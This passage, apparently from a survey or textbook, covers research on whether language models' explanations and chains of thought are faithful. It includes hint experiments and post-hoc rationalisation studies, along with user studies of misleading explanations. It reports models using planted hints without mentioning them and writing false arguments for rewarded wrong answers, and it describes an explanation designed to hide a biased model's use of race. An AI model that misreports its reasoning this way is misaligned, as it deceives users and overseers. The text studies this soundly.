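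The model is far smaller than commercial models, so it is unclear whether the method will work at their scale. Bushnaq and colleagues still use attribution graphs to study how the parts interact on a given prompt. Because the parts come from the model's own weights, there is no mismatch between copy and original, but the graphs must still leave out most of the computation to be readable.

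## Judging a language model's own account of its answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for the sum of 36 and 59. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the attribution graph for the answer showed a different one.

In the graph, the model computes the rough size and the last digit in parallel. One path combines "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" to get "a sum near 92". The other works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

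The reply about carrying the 1 is a **self-explanation**, a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. The part about 6 and 9 has some basis in the graph, but the carried 1 does not. This doesn't prove that the model didn't carry the 1, because the graph describes a simplified copy of the model and leaves much out. The evidence for the memorised table is stronger. In another text, the model had to use addition to work out a year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model gets the last digit from the table.

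Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusts the weights until the model gets sums right, regardless of the method it uses. The model learns to explain addition by imitating its training text, where people usually describe carrying the 1. Nobody wrote down the method in the graph, so the model had no description of it to imitate. Its reply is both plausible and unfaithful because it gives the explanation a person would have given.

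In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue more generally that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, because it writes the explanation with the same word-by-word prediction as everything else. They conclude that genuine introspection is unlikely.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a **chain of thought**, before they answer. This could be more faithful than a later account because the model can use it to reach the answer. But *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) warns that reasoning written before an answer didn't necessarily cause it. Its test cuts the chain off after each sentence and makes the model answer from what is left. If the answer stops changing early in the chain, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest. That later reasoning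 can still be faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to the answer.

### Hints that models used but didn't mention

In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether chains of thought mention something known to have influenced the answer. The experimenters adapted a method that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, inserting a hint into a multiple-choice question that pointed sometimes to the right answer and sometimes to a wrong one. One hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and another put the answer in fake metadata. For a third, the experimenters told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use it.

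The experimenters first checked that the model had used the hint. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D without a hint and C when given a hint for C. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

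The test is convincing because the experimenters added the hint themselves, so they know one cause of the answer. A chain of thought that argues for C without mentioning the hint has the same fault as the lender's letter that attributes the decision to income and payments but leaves out the postcode. The unfaithful chains were substantially longer than the faithful ones on average, so the hint wasn't left out to save space.

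Training the model to reason better helped only a little. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, hoping that it would rely more on its chain of thought and so mention hints more often. The rate of mentioning hints rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they admitted using the hints less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

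These percentages count how often chains of thought mention one planted cause, the hint, and don't measure how often they are faithful in general. A chain that mentions the hint could still misdescribe everything else. Anthropic also acknowledges that the quiz questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down the reasoning it uses.

Hint tests also need models that follow hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models increasingly resist hints, and that when a hint doesn't change the answer, there is no hidden influence to look for. They call this the vanishing signal problem. A model that ignores every hint is more robust, but the test can't show whether its explanations are faithful.

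### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. The final version of the paper, revised for a 2026 conference, has 4,834 pairs about places, films, books and other subjects.

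One pair of questions compares the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered yes by the same reasoning, but it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents and answered no again. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200.

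Arcuschin and colleagues call this pattern **implicit post-hoc rationalisation**. They suggest that the wording of some questions inclines the model towards yes or no, and that the model then writes an argument for that answer. They asked each question ten times and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
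2. Across all questions of that type, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
3. The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

The table shows some of the results. "Thinking" means that the model writes a long chain of thought before its reply.

| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
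| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

Earlier versions of the study reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%. The rates fell when Arcuschin and colleagues removed more of the ambiguous questions, for which the same answer to both versions of the question might be reasonable. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. Ambiguity can't explain most of GPT-4o-mini's 13.49% rate, but it could explain many of the failures of models with rates below 1%.

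Another possible explanation for the results is that reversing a question leads the model to recall different facts, such as a different release date for the same film, and that it then reasons honestly from them. Arcuschin and colleagues checked which facts the models cited. In the median model, faulty recall could account for 52% of the unfaithful pairs, where the facts were inconsistent but the argument didn't change. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but argued differently, as in the river example, which recall can't explain. They also found that a probe could partly predict the leaning from the model's internal numbers before the reasoning began. This fits their account, but a probe can find information that a model doesn't use.

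Imitating human explanations seems to matter more here than training to please users. The rate was 3.25% for Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained only to predict text, and 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B, which was also trained as an assistant.

A low rate doesn't show that a model's reasoning is faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of 36 + 59 would pass such a test, because the model could also answer 95 for 59 + 36 and again claim to have carried the 1. Arcuschin and colleagues say that consistent behaviour is necessary for fidelity but not sufficient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on only two pairs when it used thinking, yet it left out most of the hints in Anthropic's test. The two rates can't be compared directly because their denominators differ, but the gap is a reason not to judge a model by one test.

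The same researchers found a different fault in answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which whole numbers $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run without extended thinking, tried one example for $n = 2$, which failed. It then cited "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that only $n = 1$ works. The answer is correct, but one failed example can't establish it, so the model must have reached it by some means other than the written argument. When the researchers showed the model this step in a separate conversation, it judged the step invalid. Memorisation may explain this answer, but similar shortcuts also appeared on problems published after the models' training data ended.

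### Measuring how much a self-explanation helps prediction

These tests find unfaithful explanations but don't measure how much true information an explanation contains. Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting what the model will do with similar inputs. Their measure, **Normalized Simulatability Gain** (NSG), compares predictions made with and without the explanation:

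$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here Acc is the share of correct predictions. The numerator is the improvement in accuracy, and the denominator is the largest possible improvement. If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the improvement is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is about 0.27 and the explanation has removed about a quarter of the errors. The same improvement from 0.90 to 0.98 would give an NSG of 0.8. An NSG of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it made predictions worse.

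The loan model shows which explanations score well on this measure. The approved applicant has a high income, a clean payment record and a favoured postcode. Someone must predict the decision after each of three separate changes: a lower income (still approved), missed payments (refused) and an unfavoured postcode (refused). Assuming that the decision stays the same gives one correct prediction. A reader of the letter "Approved for income and payment record" would expect a refusal after each of the first two changes and an approval after the third. That is also right only once, so the letter's NSG is 0. The explanation "Approved for payment record and postcode" leads to three correct predictions and an NSG of 1.

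Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets, including medical records, census data, bank marketing records and dilemmas for self-driving cars. For six of them, they turned each record into a short description and asked a model for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and an explanation. They then chose a **counterfactual**, a related input that differs in some features. Most were other records from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. The researchers chose existing records to avoid impossible cases, which a program can easily produce by changing one feature at a time. When they tried such a method on breast-cancer records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

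Five other language models acted as predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each saw the original case, the answer and the counterfactual, and predicted the new answer with and without the explanation. The study covered 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, with these results for five of them:

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
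|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive NSG, between 11.0% and 36.5%. Larger Qwen models scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest. Chance accounts for part of the remaining error, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

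Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors made wrong predictions after reading it. Such explanations made up about 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models listed in the paper, or 5% to 15% across models in its summary. The label is a little too strong, because it also covers cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve, killing four women who were crossing on a red signal. It chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the four men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

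Both models spared the women each time, which suggests that gender affected the choice and that the stated principle did not determine it. But each model answered each version only once, so chance could have contributed. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that its choice was arbitrary. Such a statement could be the most faithful explanation available, but NSG can't be used to check whether it is true without repeated runs.

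### Whether a helpful explanation is a faithful one

A positive NSG shows that an explanation helped the predictors, but it could help without describing how the model reached its answer. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected small changes in the input to change the answer. They made this mistake in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 12% to 20% after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues think the explanations corrected a bias in the predictors. But any confident argument for the original answer might make predictors expect fewer changes, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached that answer.

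To check for this, they replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. These substitutes worked nearly as well.

| Models being predicted | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
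| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Between 88% and 95% of the gain therefore remains when a different model, with no access to the computation, writes the explanation. That model's reasons may still be true of the first, because models trained on similar text may judge heart disease by similar signs. Only the difference of about 2 to 4 percentage points is evidence that a model's own explanation contains information about that model that another model's explanation would miss.

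The difference is small but consistent, and it conflicts with the claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues that models have no access to their own processes. Part of it could come from chains of thought that the other models hadn't seen, but the Gemma models, which don't write such chains, still had an advantage of 1.7 points. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence of introspection. It may instead reflect stable habits. A model that weighs an employee's years of service heavily may also tend to write about years of service, without any access to how it reached this particular answer. Either way, the explanation would carry some true information about the model.

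The choice of counterfactuals can also hide an unfaithful explanation. Suppose the lender's records contain only two people who resemble the approved applicant. One has a low income and an unfavoured postcode, and the other has missed payments. The lender refused both. Someone who relies on the misleading letter, which cites income and payments, correctly predicts both refusals, while someone who assumes the decision stays the same is wrong both times. The letter's NSG rises from 0 to 1, although the postcode, not income, caused the first refusal. Using real records avoids impossible cases but keeps the correlations that make causes hard to tell apart.

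One of the study's examples has the same difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned over $50,000, and explained this mainly by her occupation. It made the opposite prediction for a Black divorced woman with the same job. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out something that affected the prediction. Because both differed between the two women, the comparison can't show whether race, marital status or both mattered. Across the income dataset, changing education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, but changing race, sex or age didn't.

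NSG also depends on how easily the predictor can use the text. For the Qwen models, explanations written for the user had a higher NSG than the chains of thought, which were over five times as long. The chains may have contained just as much true information in a form that was harder to use. The explanations also helped some predictors more than others. They raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 11.9 points, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's, which was more accurate without them, by only 4.8.

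The average can also hide a subject on which explanations make predictions worse. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes records but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where all the Gemma models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so predictors did better without reading its reasons. A developer who plans to use self-explanations for ethical questions would learn little from the overall figure.

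### Objections to changing the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to most existing tests of self-explanations because the tests change the input and assume that the resulting change in output reveals the model's reasons. Removal tests for feature attributions make the same assumption. Their first objection is that a language model can give different answers to an identical prompt, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the edit caused the change. Repeated runs can address this problem. Arcuschin and colleagues ran every question ten times. Mayne and colleagues estimated that randomness accounted for about a third of Qwen3-32B's shortfall from a perfect NSG and about a seventh of Gemma 3 27B's.

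They also object that language models are sensitive to changes that people consider trivial. Removing a comma can change an answer, and so can asking for an explanation. A tester who deletes a word may therefore be measuring the effect of the altered format. Adding harmless rewordings as a control would show how large that effect is. But this sensitivity also counts against the self-explanations. If removing a comma changed the answer, the comma was one of the answer's causes, and an explanation that gives only sensible reasons omits it.

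Models can also fall back on what they learned in training. Some still predict the sentiment of a text after a tester has removed every word that expresses sentiment. Herrewijnen and colleagues say this could show that an explanation citing those words was unfaithful. It could also mean that the model used the words when they were present and guessed once they were gone. A removal test alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

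Finally, they object to the altered text, because an unnatural prompt can lead a model to refuse, and counterfactuals written by a language model may contain patterns that another model can recognise and exploit. Mayne and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using real records.

These objections are strongest against tests that make one change and run the model once, but they don't rule out more careful experiments. For the driving dilemma, a tester could run both versions many times, reword them without changing the facts, and swap the genders and the positions of the two groups separately. If GPT-5.2 kept sparing the women, its stated preference for staying on course would be a poor explanation of its choices.

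## How plausible but unfaithful explanations mislead users

A bad explanation can give someone a false belief about how a model works or persuade them to accept a wrong output. The approved loan applicant who reads "Approved for income and payment record" now thinks her postcode didn't matter. Her approval may be sound, but if she moves to an unfavoured postcode, her next application will fail. A well-written reason for a refusal can convince a loan officer to let it stand when the applicant would have repaid.

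Faithful explanations can also cause the second harm. "Refused because of her postcode" may accurately describe the model's reasons and still help persuade the officer. An experiment that varies only whether the model's answer is right therefore tests whether explanations make people too trusting, but reveals little about fidelity. Several of the newest experiments vary only this.

### A biased bail model that looked fair

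Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested the first harm with a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They showed 47 law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 some familiarity, the 37 features recorded for about 32,000 defendants. They then asked which features a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list to leave out, while earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court topped the list to use.

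Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that the students ought to reject. It used race and gender, ignored the two features the students most wanted, and was right about 83% of the defendants in the test data. The model was a short set of if-then rules, with one group for African American defendants and another for everyone else. For example, it rated an African American man who paid no rent as risky, but had no such rule for other men.

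They also wrote three explanations of the model, each a set of rules that closely reproduced its outputs. In the main test, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations. Each student said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who would deploy it |
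|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so 9.1% is probably one student out of eleven. The gap between 70% and 88% could come from one or two people, so it is weak evidence that adding welcome features increases trust. The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is far too large to explain that way. The students' written reasons are also consistent with this larger gap, since they were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani had told everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but most readers of the last two explanations trusted the model anyway.

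The experiment varied which features the explanations named but held their agreement with the model's outputs almost constant, so fidelity in Craven and Shavlik's narrow sense barely changed. The first explanation was also partly wrong about the model, because it included two features the model ignored, jail terms and missed court dates. Its readers still reached much the same verdict as the students who saw the real rules, because it kept the two features that mattered to them.

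Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the explanations to mislead, so their figures don't show how often ordinary methods produce explanations this misleading. Their model was also a readable set of rules, not a deep network. Without a readable model, they couldn't have established what the students thought of the model itself.

### Why 98% agreement did not protect the students

Suppose that two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value, and that users consider $x_1$ acceptable and $x_2$ prohibited. If a model outputs yes when $x_2 \geq 0$ and its explanation outputs yes when $x_1 \geq 0$, the two will agree about every person in the population, but the explanation will identify the wrong feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani use this example to prove that an explanation can agree perfectly with a model and still mislead users.

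Real features rarely match so exactly, so they also prove a result for approximate matches. Let $L$ be the share of people on whom two sets of rules disagree. Let $B$ be the model, $E$ the best explanation that may use any feature, and $E_+$ an explanation that avoids the prohibited ones. Then

$$L(E_+, B) \leq L(E, B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$$

The term $\epsilon_R$ is how often the model disagrees with the best alternative model that avoids the prohibited features. It is small if other features can stand in for race and gender. The term $\epsilon_A$ is the extra error from keeping race and gender out of an explanation of that alternative model, which should be close to zero because the alternative model doesn't use them. If the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model on 1% of people, $\epsilon_R$ is 1% and $\epsilon_A$ is zero, then someone can write an explanation that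 hides race and gender and disagrees with the model on at most 3% of people.

This is probably easier when records have more features, because there are more possible stand-ins. For example, the third explanation in the experiment used home ownership, children, marriage and college education, some of which may have carried information about race. Similarly, the lender's misleading letter would match almost every decision if high income and a favoured postcode nearly always went together.

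Agreement with the model doesn't protect users here because it is averaged over the people in the data, among whom the stand-in and the prohibited feature are correlated. A tester can separate the two by changing only a defendant's race and running the model again. According to the third explanation, the model's answer should never change, but for some defendants it will. The students couldn't run this test because they saw only a page of rules.

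### What people trust when fidelity and expectation conflict

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, varied fidelity directly and separately from plausibility. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising a company or regulator on whether to recommend image classifiers. Each participant saw a picture, a highlighted region and a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The score represented the share of slightly altered inputs on which the explanation and the model give the same or similar outputs.

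The highlighted region was either where an expert would look or somewhere irrelevant, and the score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The models were fictional. Han and colleagues drew the highlights by hand and assigned the scores. They told participants that each picture came from a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

The study used three tasks. The first was to tell lobar pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, which only the doctors knew how to do. The second was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which Han and colleagues taught only to the students. The third was to tell two butterfly species apart, which the researchers taught to both groups so that both would be experts. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

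The table gives average differences in these ratings for the first two tasks.

| Comparison | Doctors, X-rays (experts) | Students, X-rays (laypeople) | Students, butterfly sex (experts) | Doctors, butterfly sex (laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected minus irrelevant region, high fidelity | 1.81 | 0.23 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Expected minus irrelevant region, low fidelity | 1.11 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
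| High minus low fidelity, expected region | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| High minus low fidelity, irrelevant region | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The second row best shows how far an unfaithful explanation misled people. With a fidelity score of 0.05, the highlighted region is almost worthless as evidence about the model, so its position should make no difference to the rating. But it made a difference of 1.11 points for the doctors looking at X-rays. The low score reduced the heatmap's influence by about two-fifths compared with the first row, but the doctors still gave the heatmap much more weight than it deserved. One doctor wrote that it was "more important than any F value stats", referring to the fidelity scores.

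The effect seems to depend on knowing the task rather than on being a doctor. The students behaved like the doctors once they knew how to sex butterflies, and the doctors didn't favour the expected region in the task they hadn't been taught. In the third task, where both groups were experts, both relied on the region and hardly at all on the score.

Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on fidelity. Their evidence for this is weaker, because only one of the four relevant comparisons was statistically significant (the 0.8 in the last column). The students' ratings of the X-ray models hardly changed with either the region or the score. Nor did the doctors ignore the score completely. Their difference of 0.82 has a p-value of 0.0026, which narrowly misses a threshold adjusted for 36 tests. (Han and colleagues print that threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is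 about 0.0014, and the results they mark as significant fit the larger number.)

Each explanation in this experiment came with a score, so participants didn't have to detect unfaithful explanations themselves. Without the scores, a layperson would have had no way to tell which ones were unfaithful. The bail experiment shows that a misleading explanation can also get a high score of this type, so a user who trusts the score can still end up with a false belief.

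### Whether heatmaps help people predict a model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested what people believe about a model by asking them to predict its answers, which is more direct than asking whether they trust it. In experiments with 1,150 people recruited online, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. They repeated this twice with new examples. Some also saw a heatmap with each picture they studied, but nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, so a heatmap couldn't give away the answer.

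One control group saw heatmaps that marked whatever was visually striking in the picture. These heatmaps didn't depend on the model, so comparing this group with people who saw no heatmap roughly tests how an uninformative explanation affects people's understanding. The table gives accuracy relative to that of people without an explanation, so 1 means no difference.

| Task | Heatmaps unrelated to the model | Six attribution methods |
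|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 0.95 | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Leaves of different plants | 1.02 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| ImageNet photographs, half of them misclassified | 0.94 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, which a heatmap can easily show. With GradCAM, people correctly predicted the model's output about 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% without an explanation. None of the six methods helped people predict the model's output on the ImageNet photographs. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, and Colin and colleagues found signs that the methods fail when people can't easily tell what in the marked region the model used.

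Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. But the drop was only about 5% on two tasks, and the third showed a slight gain. Any harm was therefore small compared with the benefit of a good heatmap on the husky task.

They also found that fidelity scores from removal tests didn't predict which methods helped people. A faithful heatmap may still be too hard to read, or the scores may not have measured fidelity well, given the faults of such tests.

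### Language models' reasons for wrong answers

Unlike a heatmap, a language model's explanation usually gives an argument for the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such arguments lead people to accept wrong answers. They chose mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited people who had finished high school, so that participants could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged the correctness of eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

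Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw either R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. The researchers call the share of accepted answers that were wrong "false trust".

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements correct |
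|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest when people saw no explanation, so their figures don't support their claim that chains of thought and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with the answer alone. One-sided explanations did raise the share of wrong answers that people accepted, but only from 54.2% to 58.0%, and chains of thought left it practically unchanged. Both had their largest effect on right answers, which people accepted more often.

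The main results lack significance tests, and the groups are small. Each judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a 7-percentage-point difference between two equally good conditions. Two-sided arguments gave the lowest false trust and the fewest accepted errors, so they are worth testing again, but their advantage over showing the answer alone is also about 7 points.

Palod and colleagues varied the kind of explanation and the correctness of the answer, but didn't measure whether any of the explanations were faithful to R1. They did ask participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the chains of thought. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments after R1 answered, so the text that people found most helpful for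 understanding R1's process didn't come from that process. R1 had produced the chains of thought on the way to its answers, though they may have been unfaithful too.

More persuasive writing doesn't seem to improve decisions either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were, which changes their plausibility but not their fidelity. People followed the AI's predictions more on average when they saw explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate. Fewer people outperformed the AI in the groups given persuasive explanations than in those given neutral explanations or predictions alone.

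### Tasks on which explanations help

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, ran three experiments with university students, and the results depended heavily on the task. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either an explanation in words or a heatmap, and could change their answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

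In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 worked on similar puzzles. One group worked alone, and the other four saw AI answers, six in ten of which were right. Cohen and colleagues measured **error recovery**, the share of wrong AI answers that participants replaced with the correct one. Error recovery was 16.2% in the group that also read a language model's explanations and 37.5% in the group that saw the probability the AI gave to each option.

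The differences in error recovery between the four AI-assisted groups weren't statistically significant (p = .055), so the revised paper of August 2026 treats them as descriptive. They aren't strong evidence that verbal explanations hide errors. The groups' overall accuracy, between 53.5% and 60.5%, didn't differ significantly either. All four groups did much better than the students who worked alone, who got 24.6% right.

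In the third experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. Again the AI was right on six questions out of ten.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
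| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the language model's explanations helped with both right and wrong answers, and this was the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. The advantage in overall accuracy is large and statistically significant. The result for error recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, which may be a copying error. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

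An LSAT explanation is an argument about a short text on the student's screen, so the student can compare a bad argument for a wrong option with the question and notice the mismatch. A verbal explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to check because the reader has to translate the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this reason among others, but the experiments also used different AI models, and the quality of the explanations may have differed. None of the three experiments varied fidelity, and a student can check an argument for an answer whether or not the model used that argument to reach it.

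In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants could check the system's explanation by opening the two documents on which it had based its verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

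One group saw explanations of the verdict that quoted and discussed the documents. Another saw explanations of why the system was certain or uncertain, also based on passages from the documents. The last group saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
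| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts (p = .164), and it made no significant difference whether the verdicts were right or wrong. People who saw explanations opened fewer documents but didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues think that explanations tied to specific evidence may make mistakes easier to notice. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

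The experiment can't show that the documents prevented over-reliance (using an AI's output when it is wrong), because every group had access to them. Choosing more research was also easy, since participants didn't have to do any. Warren and colleagues sized the study to detect medium effects, so it may have missed a small increase in over-reliance. Like Cohen and colleagues, they varied whether the AI was right but not whether its explanations were faithful.

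### When users can detect a bad explanation

People can catch a wrong answer if they know enough to judge it themselves. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they knew how to solve it. When participants said they knew the answer immediately and then saw only the AI's answer, they judged it correctly 80.0% of the time. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, their accuracy was 46.7%, slightly worse than guessing. Explanations raised that to between 51.2% and 58.9%, still well below the 80.0% they reached when they said they knew the answer.

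Participants judged answers more accurately when they found the chain of thought unhelpful. They accepted 35.6% of those answers and were right in 66.7% of their judgements, compared with 86.7% accepted and 55.8% right when they found it helpful. A confusing chain of thought seems to have served as a warning, because most of the answers that came with one were wrong. A developer who rewrites such chains to read more smoothly could remove the warning without correcting the answer.

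Unfaithfulness is harder to notice because it may leave no sign in the explanation. The rules that hid race and gender from the law students contained no contradiction or obvious gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is sound arithmetic and gives the right answer, so a reader who checks every step will find no error. Subject knowledge can even make users easier to mislead. The doctors in Han and colleagues' experiment knew where to look in an X-ray, so they found an unfaithful heatmap more convincing when it marked the right place.

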